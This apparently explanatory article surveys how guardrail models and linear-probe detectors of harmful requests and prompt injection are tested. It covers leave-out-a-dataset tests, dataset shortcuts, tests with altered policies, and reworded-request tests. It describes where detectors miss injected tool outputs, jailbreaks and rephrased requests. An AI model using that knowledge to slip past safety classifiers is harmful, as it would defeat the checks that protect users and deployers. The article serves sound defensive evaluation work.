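The classifiers were *linear probes*. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The language model itself doesn't change. For Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin used the 4,096 activations from the final layer at the end of the user's message.

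| Language model | AUC in five-fold cross-validation | AUC with the dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 7.9 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.3 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.9 |

Each gap is the difference between the two AUCs, and Fomin gives the range as 8.0 to 16.5 points. For Llama, the drop means that the probe ranks a harmless item above a harmful one in about one of every 11 pairs instead of one in 250. Six of the datasets come with official test sets, and on these the Llama probe had an AUC of 0.997. These test sets didn't reveal the drop because they came from the same sources as the training data.

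The average hides large differences between datasets:

| Left-out dataset | Share harmful | Accuracy with the source in training | Accuracy with the source left out | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
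| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. For example, deepset's official test set has only 116 items, so chance alone could produce its 2.5-point drop. Chance is unlikely to explain drops of 15 to 25 points.

HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, has no official split for comparison, but the probe caught only 42.8 percent of the requests when HarmBench was left out of training. It caught 90.8 percent of AdvBench, which also consists of harmful requests. Results on one language model are also a poor guide to results on another. The probe on Llama caught 98.9 percent of InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, while the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

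The pooled figure of 0.912 may be somewhat too low. It combines predictions from 17 probes, so it compares a harmful item scored by one probe with a harmless item scored by another, and the probes may score on different scales. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) warns that this kind of pooling can bias AUC downward.

Datasets with a single label add a second problem. With ten equal datasets, five harmful and five harmless, leaving out a harmful one makes the training data 44 percent harmful, and leaving out a harmless one makes it 56 percent harmful. A classifier influenced by that balance would always lean toward the wrong label for the dataset left out. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) demonstrates the effect for tests that leave out single items. Fomin gave the two classes equal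 weight in training, which should remove most of this bias. Most of the accuracy figures for single datasets, which don't involve pooling, also show large drops.

Fomin reports selecting each model's layer and reading position by overall accuracy on the left-out datasets, which is a form of selection on the test and inflates the result. On BIPIA, a set of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code, the Llama probe was right 63.1 percent of the time at layer 31 but only 14.2 percent at layer 25.

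Part of the lost accuracy comes from the threshold. Fomin used 0.5 throughout, but the best threshold for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Using 0.01 everywhere would have raised the pooled F1 from 0.793 to 0.848. But a deployer can't find the best threshold for a new source without labeled examples from it.

A probe can also have a good AUC on a left-out dataset but very poor recall. David and Fomin (2026) set the false positive rate at 1 percent in *Prompted to Discriminate*, a follow-up with 13 datasets. On WildJailbreak, the Llama probe had an AUC of 0.917 but a recall of 18 percent. On Mosscap, the figures were 0.828 and 4.9 percent.

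### Recognizing the dataset instead of the attack

Six of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only harmful items and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe that recognizes one of these eleven datasets can label its items correctly. Mosscap, for instance, contains attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password, and every item opens with the same instructions to the chatbot about keeping the password secret. A probe trained on some Mosscap items can learn to treat those instructions as a sign of attack. It will then label new Mosscap items perfectly, but it would also flag an innocent question to the same chatbot.

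Fomin tested how recognizable the datasets were by training a classifier to identify the source of each item. The classifier used the output of a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognizable concept. The classifier was right 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 89.1 percent using raw activations and 5.6 percent for guessing.

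Image researchers have known about this problem since at least 2011, when Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to name the dataset an image came from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeats the experiment with three large modern datasets and reports 84.7 percent accuracy. In medicine, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) that systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The systems looked accurate but failed at new hospitals.

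A probe may not use the differences between datasets even when they are easy to recognize, so Fomin also measured how much each feature's weight depended on a single dataset. Let *w* be the feature's weight when the classifier trains on all the datasets, and *w*(−*i*) its weight when dataset *i* is left out. The feature's *retention* is the smallest value of *w*(−*i*) / *w* across the datasets. Suppose the full weight is 2.0, and it becomes 1.9, 1.8 and 0.2 when datasets A, B and C are each left out. The ratios are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, so the retention is 0.10, and nearly all of the weight came from having C in the training data. A negative retention means that leaving out a dataset turned the feature from evidence of harm into evidence of harmlessness, or the reverse.

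Fomin applied this to the 50 autoencoder features with the largest weights in the Llama classifier and counted 14 of them, or 28 percent, as shortcuts because their retention was below 0.5. The share depends heavily on the cutoff, falling to 14 percent at 0.3 and rising to 56 percent at 0.7. Eight of the 14 features barely distinguish harmful from harmless items. The other six occur at least one and a half times as often in harmful items, so they look like real warning signs until someone retrains the classifier without a particular dataset. One of these six kept only 3 percent of its weight when jayavibhav was left out.

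However, low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, even a good sign of that attack will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Mosscap accounts for six of the fourteen features, and it is the only source of password-extraction attacks apart from the small dataset that Fomin merged with it.

Removing all fourteen features lowered the mean AUC on datasets with both labels only from 0.867 to 0.866, presumably because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

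Another experiment suggests why the problem is hard to fix. Fomin found the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best revealed the source dataset and removed them before training the probe. This lowered the overall result on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, though it should have raised it if dataset identity were only a distraction. Removing 16 random directions changed the result by only 0.02 points. The result on one set of email attacks rose by 21.4 points, while the result on InjecAgent fell by 34.4. The information that identifies a dataset apparently overlaps with the information that identifies an attack, so removing the first also removes some of the second.

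This was one of seven standard fixes that Fomin tried. Another penalized the classifier for revealing the source dataset. Three gave different weights to datasets or attack categories, one rebalanced harmful and harmless items, and one switched off the shortcut features in Gemma-3-27B. The best of them gained 0.7 points. Fomin did not tune them exhaustively, but the result is consistent with earlier research. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods meant to help classifiers handle new kinds of data and found that ordinary training, done carefully, did as well as any of them.

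David and Fomin had more success by changing the probe's input. They added a short instruction after the user's message that asked the language model to classify the message as malicious or benign, and used the activations at the end of that instruction. On left-out datasets, this raised the average AUC by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 for Qwen3.5-9B. Llama's average recall at a 1 percent false positive rate rose from about 31 to 51 percent, so the probe still missed about half of the attacks. Asking for a choice between the meaningless labels A and B improved Llama's AUC almost as much, but its recall fell.

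### Instruction patterns and trigger words

Fomin's study shows that probes lose accuracy on new sources but does not establish what they had learned. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined that question in *False Sense of Security* with much narrower training data: one harmful dataset and one harmless set of everyday instructions. Probes on seven language models correctly classified at least 98.8 percent of new items from the same two datasets. They caught between 0 and 30.5 percent of harmful items on HarmBench, and between 0.4 and 43.4 percent on AdvBench.

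These results are much worse than Fomin's. With Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues' two probes caught 15.2 and 41.7 percent of AdvBench, against 90.8 percent for Fomin's. The studies differ in several ways, but much of the gap is probably because Fomin's probe was trained on 16 other datasets, including HarmBench.

Wang and colleagues first tried a far simpler classifier, which only counts words and short phrases. On data similar to its training data, its accuracy ranged from 84 to 100 percent and was mostly above 95. Because counting words is enough to do well on this test, a probe's high score on it is no evidence that the probe has learned anything about harm.

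They then had GPT-4o turn harmful requests into harmless ones with the same structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37 percent of these as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests to break the pattern, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100 percent, so the wording of an instruction was evidently enough to trigger the probes. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

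It isn't too surprising that a probe learns the form of a request when nearly every training request in that form is harmful. WildGuard's training data includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which should make this shortcut less useful. The results may therefore not carry over to guardrails trained on data like this.

The language models did much better than the probes. When Wang and colleagues asked three of them whether a request was harmful, they were right on 96.5 to 99.8 percent of AdvBench and HarmBench and on at least 99.8 percent of the harmless instructions. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. That seems right for plain requests, though this comparison didn't include the look-alikes. Fomin also asked Llama-3.1-8B directly and found that it caught 85.8 percent of plain harmful requests but only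 7.1 percent of attacks hidden in other content. Results varied widely with the wording of the question. Across four versions, recall on hidden attacks ranged from 11 to 93 percent, and the false positive rate from 0.5 to 18.9 percent.

### Guardrails that outsiders cannot retrain

An outside tester usually can't retrain a released guardrail with one of its datasets left out. Fomin instead ran two of Meta's guardrails unmodified on the whole collection and compared them with the Llama probe, which was always tested on a dataset left out of its training. The table shows recall, with the probe's threshold set to match each guardrail's false positive rate on harmless datasets.

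| Kind of attack | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe at the same false positive rate (0.4%) | Llama Guard 3 | Probe at the same false positive rate (3.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 45.8% | 97.4% | 63.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 55.6% |
| Attacks hidden in other content | 37.3% | 20.5% | 27.4% | 60.4% |
| Password extraction | 100.0% | 11.5% | 15.2% | 54.1% |

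Each guardrail does well on the attacks it was built for. Llama Guard enforces a policy on harmful content, and much of what it missed did not request harmful content. Prompt Guard is designed to detect attempts to override instructions, and largely not to catch plain harmful requests. The probe had the advantage of training on the same broad mixture of attacks as the test and using a threshold set on the test's own harmless items. Even so, Prompt Guard beat it on three of the four kinds of attack. The comparison helps show what a guardrail doesn't cover, but not which system generalizes best.

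*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared the scores of fifteen released prompt injection detectors on three benchmarks, BIPIA, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and checked the detectors' training data where it was public. AgentDojo and τ-bench contain the output of software tools that an AI agent uses. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the detector PIGuard, whose training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, caught 95.1 percent of the attacks in BIPIA but only 2.1 percent of those in AgentDojo.

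The detectors' ranking on BIPIA was practically unrelated to their ranking on AgentDojo, with a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 would mean the same order. Even between the two agent benchmarks, the correlation was only 0.28. Models in the rebuilt ImageNet test stayed in nearly the same order, but here a buyer who picks the top detector on one benchmark may get one of the worst for another use.

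Liu's audit also suggests that the form of the training data matters more than which attacks it includes. PIGuard's training data contained 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu inserted into τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1 percent of those in its training data and 55.8 percent of the others. Horizon-Labs' detector, which performed best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on agent-style inputs, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks.

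### Choosing what to leave out

A left-out dataset tests generalization only to the extent that it differs from the datasets still used for training. When Fomin left out AdvBench, the training data still included HarmBench, and vice versa. When Fomin left out all the datasets in a category at once, accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1 to 44.6 percent, while accuracy on jailbreaks and hidden attacks fell by about a point. A developer worried about a new kind of harm should therefore leave out the whole category.

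Duplicates across datasets cause the same problem. Fomin found that 10.5 percent of items, all of them harmless, had an exact duplicate in another dataset, and expects removing them to widen the gap. Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, screened for overlap before choosing datasets. About 15 percent of AdvBench and 10 percent of HarmBench had a close paraphrase in another source, so Narendra excluded both. The safeguard dataset also failed the screen because it shared stock phrases with other sources. Those shared phrases may partly explain why Fomin's probe lost so little on it.

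Narendra also left out one attack source and one harmless source together in each round, so the attacks and the harmless examples in the test both came from new sources. Linear probes on four guardrail models, including WildGuard and ShieldGemma, still had average AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on direct attacks and 0.96 to 0.98 on attacks hidden in other content. In seven of eight comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the guardrail's own verdict. Narendra chose one layer per guardrail and attack type using scores averaged over all the rounds, so each test source had some influence on the choice, but this is unlikely to account for much of the result. Probes can evidently do fairly well on new sources when the training data is balanced and the underlying model is already a guardrail.

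The higher figures need more caution, because leaving out one dataset can't expose a shortcut that all the datasets share. Narendra's hidden attacks came from benchmarks that embed them in documents and tool outputs, while the harmless texts were ordinary prompts, instructions and emails. A probe could score well by recognizing embedded material, whether or not it contained an attack. Liu's results show this danger in one detector, which wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of ordinary web pages but 66.9 percent of harmless tool outputs from τ-bench. DeGrave and colleagues likewise warn that testing on outside data is not enough to rule out shortcuts, because that data may contain them too.

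Fomin advises choosing datasets that differ in attack type and format, and checking how distinct they are by training a classifier to tell which dataset an example came from. If the datasets were made in similar ways, the test will understate how much performance drops in real use. If they differ from the product's real traffic, the test may overstate or understate the drop. For example, if the guardrail will have to read tool outputs, the test's harmless examples should include some. Even a well-chosen dataset is fixed in advance, so the test doesn't measure performance against an adaptive attacker.

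## Testing under a harm policy the guardrail was not trained on

A guardrail can do well on a dataset left out of its training and still do poorly under a company policy that differs from the one it was trained on. Guardrails such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let the company supply its own policy as text, but they may not follow it. Evaluators test this by changing the policy and keeping the guardrail the same.

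### Why a guardrail may ignore its policy

Suppose every training example contains the same policy, which lists 12 categories of harm, followed by a request and its label. Because the policy never changes, the guardrail can get every label right from the request alone, and training never penalizes it for ignoring the policy. Such a guardrail will probably keep flagging questions about guns after a deployer deletes the weapons category, and keep allowing recommendations of particular shares after the deployer adds a rule against them.

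*SingGuard* (2026), which introduces a guardrail for text and images, describes this as a shortcut between surface patterns and fixed labels. An ordinary benchmark can't reveal the problem, because all its labels follow one policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) gives the example of LlavaGuard, an image guardrail whose developers present it as configurable but trained and tested it under a single policy.

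### Changing the policy and keeping the model

Evaluators can run the test by taking a benchmark with a different policy, giving the guardrail that policy as text, and comparing its score with its score on a familiar benchmark. This is realistic, but the new requests may be harder, so evaluators need a control. The natural choice is the guardrail's base model, the general-purpose model that the developers fine-tuned to make it. If the guardrail loses 14 points and its base model loses 4, the new benchmark is probably somewhat harder, but the guardrail's training most likely explains the other 10 points.

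The other way is to keep the requests and edit the policy so that the correct label changes. Suppose a guardrail flags 90 of 100 requests that each break one rule, and still flags 60 of those 90 after the tester deletes that rule. Its recall under the original policy is 90 percent, but it changed its decision in only 30 of the 90 cases where it should have. This method doesn't need a control for difficulty because the requests are identical. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies the method to images, using pairs that share an image but have different correct decisions.

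### From general harms to financial risks

Liu and colleagues, most of whom work at the financial data company Bloomberg, used the first method to test five guardrails from Meta, Google and IBM. The familiar test was Aegis 2.0, with 12 general categories such as violence and profanity. The unfamiliar one was FinancialRisk, Bloomberg's set of 2,333 requests, with eight categories such as financial misconduct and disclosure of confidential information. For each test, the researchers replaced the policy in the guardrail's prompt with the benchmark's own.

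| Guardrail | Guardrail's F1, general to financial | Base model's F1, general to financial | Guardrail's extra loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.73 to 0.58 | 0.72 to 0.54 | −3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.77 to 0.65 | 0.83 to 0.81 | 10 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.84 to 0.65 | 0.82 to 0.81 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.84 to 0.70 | 0.84 to 0.80 | 10 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.85 to 0.83 | 0.83 to 0.86 | 5 |

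These figures come from the paper's tables. Its text gives slightly different figures in places, such as a fall from 0.76 to 0.62 for Llama Guard 3 8B.

The base models of Llama Guard 3 8B and both versions of ShieldGemma, which served as controls, lost between 1 and 4 points on the same requests, so the guardrails' drops can't be explained by the financial test being much harder in general. The score of IBM's Granite Guardian barely fell, possibly because IBM designed it to detect an unusually broad set of risks, though its base model still did slightly better on the financial test.

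Llama Guard 3 1B's 15-point fall looks worse than the 12-point fall of the 8B version, but its control, the base model, fell by 18. That doesn't prove that the small guardrail adapts well, because the base model can barely do the task and so is not a very useful control. It flagged far too much on both tests, with a recall of 0.98 on each and a precision that fell from 0.57 to 0.38. Its F1 probably fell because a smaller share of the financial requests are harmful.

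Most of the guardrails' loss was in recall. On the financial test, Llama Guard 3 8B and its base model had almost the same precision, 0.80 and 0.79, but the guardrail caught 55 percent of the harmful requests and the base model 83 percent. ShieldGemma 2B flagged essentially no harmless requests but missed more than half of the harmful ones. A lower threshold might recover some of these misses, but Liu and colleagues scored only final verdicts, so how much is unclear. They also gave the guardrails and the base models different prompts, which could explain part of the difference.

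The pattern of misses does suggest that the unfamiliar policy contributed to them. The average miss rate across seven models, including the base model of Llama Guard 3 8B, was 57 percent for financial impartiality and 54 percent for confidential disclosure, two categories that general policies hardly cover. It was 17 percent for personal information, which they do cover.

Liu and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that general-purpose models consistently beat guardrails on unfamiliar policies. When they asked each model to name the category that a harmful request violated, four of the five guardrails did better than their base models on the financial test. ShieldGemma 2B, for example, had an F1 of 0.44, against 0.19 for its base model. Guardrail training seems to have made these models worse at detecting unfamiliar harms, but not at categorizing them.

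### Training on edited policies

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose augmented policy training, which varies the policy so that a guardrail has to use it to get the labels right. They took 24,096 labeled requests from Aegis 2.0 and added a second copy of each with an altered policy. In 16,344 of the copies, they deleted one to five categories at random and renumbered the rest, always keeping at least one violated category if the request was harmful. For the other 7,752, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet tightened the policy to prohibit a request that had been harmless. For example, a question about whether people may eat any animal became a violation after the model added a category on the ethical treatment of animals.

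The researchers then compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning on the original data. They also used Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 harmful requests in both familiar and new categories.

| Model and training | F1, general harms | F1, financial risks | Recall, Do-Not-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, no guardrail training | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
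| Llama 3.2 1B, augmented policy training | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2 2B, no guardrail training | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B, augmented policy training | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Llama gains a lot from augmented training, and the resulting 1B guardrail beats Llama Guard 3 8B by 18 points on financial risks. The same training only brings Gemma back to roughly its score before fine-tuning, so a bank that cared only about the financial policy could have used Gemma as it was. Gemma's recall on Do-Not-Answer is also lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

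Further experiments with Llama suggest that the edits matter, not just the larger training set. Training on exact duplicates gave an F1 of 0.67 on financial risks, slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Shuffling the categories gave 0.73, and deleting some gave 0.77. Tightening definitions without deleting categories produced a guardrail that caught every harmful request, but half of what it flagged was harmless. Only deleting and tightening together reached 0.83.

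Ordinary fine-tuning had an even worse effect on naming categories. After it, Llama's F1 on this task was 0.80 on general harms but 0.02 on financial ones, where the untrained model had scored 0.19. This is probably because a code such as "S8" had meant the same category throughout training, so the guardrail had learned that meaning. Augmented training raised the financial score to 0.39. *AdaGuard* (2026), which presents a newer guardrail for AI agents, addresses this problem by varying the rule labels from one input to the next, so that no label has a permanent meaning.

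There are two reasons to be careful with the remedy. First, Liu and colleagues used 800 other FinancialRisk requests for validation while developing it, so they had already worked with the financial policy even though it was absent from the training data. Second, their edits can make a harmless request forbidden but never make a harmful one allowed. They considered the reverse edit too error-prone to automate, since a request may break several rules at once. But a deployer who narrows a rule or adds an exemption needs the guardrail to allow requests that were previously forbidden. SingGuard's developers train in both directions, for example by adding an exemption and relabeling the request as safe.

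### Specialization across eight domains

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails in eight domains, including social media, education, law and computer code. The researchers collected more than 150 policy documents from companies, regulators and professional bodies, and extracted over 1,000 rules. For each rule, a language model with little or no safety training wrote requests that broke it, and the researchers then generated harmless counterparts on the same topics. The dataset has more than 100,000 items, split roughly evenly between rule-breaking and harmless. Two of the researchers work at Virtue AI, an AI security company that helped fund the project.

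The table gives F1 scores for six of the guardrails. LLM Guard here uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, and GDPR is the European Union's data protection law.

| Guardrail | Messaging platforms | GDPR | Finance | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| WildGuard | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| LLM Guard | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
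| Llama Guard 4 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The guardrails are strong in different areas. Llama Guard 4 does well on cybersecurity but catches almost nothing under the GDPR. Granite Guardian has the best score on finance, which is consistent with its small loss in Liu and colleagues' test.

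Scores vary less within a domain. WildGuard's F1 is 0.76 on messaging platforms, 0.74 on online communities and 0.76 on streaming services. Kang and colleagues take this consistency as evidence that guardrails have learned something broader about each domain and are not merely overfitting to narrow categories.

That is possible, but the evidence is weak. Social media companies forbid many of the same things, and the same pipeline generated the test items for all of them, so a guardrail overfitted to typical content moderation would also score about the same on all three. Scores can also vary within a domain. LLM Guard scores 0.51 on the EU AI Act and 0.75 on the GDPR, which belong to the same domain. Even when scores are consistent, they can be consistently poor. Llama Guard 3 1B stays between 0.46 and 0.52 everywhere, but about half of what it flags is harmless, roughly what random guessing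 would achieve on a balanced test. Kang and colleagues also didn't test the guardrails' base models, so it is hard to tell whether a domain is unfamiliar to a guardrail or just difficult.

Their results do support Liu and colleagues on the kind of error to expect. For social media, average precision was 0.70 and average recall was 0.48, so the guardrails missed harmful content much more often than they blocked harmless content. Scores for successive versions of Llama Guard also suggest that much of the problem is categories missing from training. Average F1 across 23 categories of Instagram's rules rose from 0.29 in the first version to 0.61 in the fourth, and F1 on misinformation rose from 0.05 to 0.69. Broader training evidently helps, though mainly with harms the developers thought to include.

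### Guardrails built to read any policy

Since 2025, several developers have released guardrails trained to apply whatever policy the user supplies. OpenAI announced two, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). Both reason about a developer's policy before labeling a text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares them with the right control, the gpt-oss models from which OpenAI made them. The test supplied several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. The larger guardrail scored 46.3 percent and its base model 32.5; the smaller one scored 43.6 and its base model 32.1.

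So specialized training helped here, unlike in most of Liu and colleagues' comparisons. But the policies were OpenAI's own and may resemble those in the training data. OpenAI also cautions that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples for one policy can still do better.

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) combined about 5,000 rules into 40,000 training policies. Its test, DynaBench, has 543 conversations and uses none of the training rules. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of only 0.13 on it. PolicyGuard-4B, introduced in *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), has the narrower task of detecting whether an AI agent's recorded actions broke a given policy. Its benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, has about 60,000 pairs of policies and action records.

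*UniGuard* reports how these guardrails did on each other's tests, measured by F1:

| Model | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Each guardrail does better than the other on its own benchmark. DynaGuard scores no better than Llama Guard on PolicyGuardBench. Because that benchmark is balanced, a program that flagged everything would score about 0.67. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, does well on both benchmarks.

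*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) weakens this comparison because it reports an F1 of 0.77 for DynaGuard-4B on PolicyGuardBench, 18 points higher than the other study, although the two agree almost exactly on Llama Guard 3 8B. They may have presented the policies to DynaGuard differently. If so, how a deployer formats a policy could matter as much as the choice of guardrail. Both studies also introduce a competing guardrail, so neither team is a neutral tester.

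### Deleting one rule

Li and colleagues also ran a more direct test by deleting only the rules that a conversation violated, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard-8B switched to "safe" in 36 percent of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, did so in 64 percent, and in 82 percent when it reasoned before answering. When the researchers removed the whole policy, all three models labeled nearly everything safe. DynaGuard therefore reacts to whether it has a policy, but much less reliably to what the policy contains.

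The order of the rules also affected accuracy, although it shouldn't. On another benchmark, reordering them lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7 to 74.2 percent and Qwen3-4B's from 75.6 to 72.8 percent. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy no longer dropped.

Li and colleagues conclude that specialized training has eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. The low flip rate is a warning, but their control, Qwen3-4B, can't establish the cause because it is not the base model of DynaGuard-8B and it also tends to answer "safe". Its F1 with the full policy was only 0.27, against 0.57 for DynaGuard, and a model that rarely flags anything has an advantage when the correct answer becomes "safe". A fairer test would also add rules that forbid harmless conversations, and would count a pair as correct only if both verdicts were right.

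### Rules with exceptions

Real policies are often long, and their rules interact. *SafePyramid*, from researchers at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, tests whether models can apply such policies, using 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies. The first has about 16 independent rules. The second has about 29, including exceptions that cancel a rule and conditions that tighten one. The third has a similar structure but uses invented terms, so a model can't rely on what it learned about harm in training. The model has to name every violated rule and no others.

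| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

This scoring is strict, and longer policies lower the result even if a model judges each rule equally well. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b matched 38.6 percent of policies with 16 rules, which implies an accuracy of about 94 percent per rule if errors are independent. At that accuracy, it would match about 18 percent of policies with 29 rules, but it matched only 2 percent. The same calculation for GPT-5.5 predicts 33 percent, close to its actual 35.3 percent. The exceptions and conditions therefore seem to make the guardrail less accurate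 on each rule, while the extra length alone would explain about all of GPT-5.5's decline.

Asking about one rule at a time, with the relevant context already organized, nearly restored the guardrail's score on exceptions and conditions. But this method requires many more calls per conversation, which would be expensive on live traffic. With invented vocabulary, the guardrail still failed on 92 percent of policies. The study didn't include the original gpt-oss models, so it can't show whether OpenAI's specialized training helped or hurt on these tasks.

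Broad comparisons of guardrails often don't test whether a model can follow a policy it wasn't trained on. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which Artificial Analysis produced in partnership with NVIDIA, compares many current models, including gpt-oss-safeguard. NVIDIA makes several of the models compared. The testers wrote one broad policy for gpt-oss-safeguard and used it unchanged on three datasets, so its scores can't show whether it would follow a different policy. Artificial Analysis says future benchmarks need to test this.

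A deployer with custom rules can run a small test of their own. Fifty requests that a change to the policy should make forbidden, and fifty that it should make allowed, would be enough to expose a guardrail that ignores the policy. The sample would be too small to rank two good guardrails that perform similarly, because a success rate of 80 percent on fifty requests has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

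## Rewording harmful requests to test guardrail models

A guardrail that follows its policy may still detect a harmful aim only when the request resembles its training data. Pairs of requests with the same aim but different wording can reveal this.

### How a paired test works

The evaluator starts with harmful requests that the policy clearly forbids and rewords each one, perhaps by leaving the aim implied or putting the request in a professional setting. Reviewers then judge whether both versions have the same aim and whether the policy forbids both. They don't see the guardrail's verdicts, because knowing that it had missed a request might lead them to judge that request harmless. The evaluator drops any pair that fails either check.

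Harmless requests need to be reworded too, because otherwise a guardrail that flags anything phrased unusually would look robust. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, reworded both harmful and harmless requests, and made some of the harmless ones sound alarming. They compared detectors at thresholds where each wrongly flagged the same number of harmless requests.

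The evaluator then compares harmful originals only with harmful rewordings. Suppose there are 200 pairs, and the guardrail catches both versions of 120, only the original of 50, only the rewording of 10, and neither version of 20. Its recall falls from 85 percent (170 of 200) on the originals to 65 percent (130 of 200) on the rewordings. If wording made no difference, the 60 pairs with different verdicts would split about evenly, so a split of 50 to 10 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

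A detector's score can also depend on who wrote the test items. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of guardrails and other detectors, used a Mistral model to write some of its harmful requests. A small Mistral model then detected a suspiciously high 97 percent of the harmful items. After an unrelated model paraphrased the synthetic requests, the small Mistral model's score fell to 94 percent, while no other system's score changed much.

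### A 57-point drop, recalculated

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (November 2025), Richard Young of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts use a business or research setting instead of stating a harmful aim. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0 percent on the public prompts to 33.8 percent on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2 to 49.7 percent, and Young suggests that it may be a better choice where new attacks are likely.

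These accuracies cover harmful and harmless prompts together, and the two test sets contain them in very different proportions. The public set has about 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the new set has about 135 and 10. A guardrail that never flagged anything would be right on 38 percent of the public prompts and 7 percent of the new ones. Its accuracy would be over 31 points lower on the new set even though it treats every prompt the same way.

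Recall on harmful prompts alone is a fairer measure, and the reported rates are enough to put bounds on it. For Qwen3Guard, the steps are:

1. It caught 82.0 percent of all 935 harmful prompts, which is 767.
2. It was right on 33.8 percent of the 145 new prompts, which is 49. At most 10 of those can be harmless, so it caught between 39 and 49 of the 135 new harmful prompts, or 29 to 36 percent.
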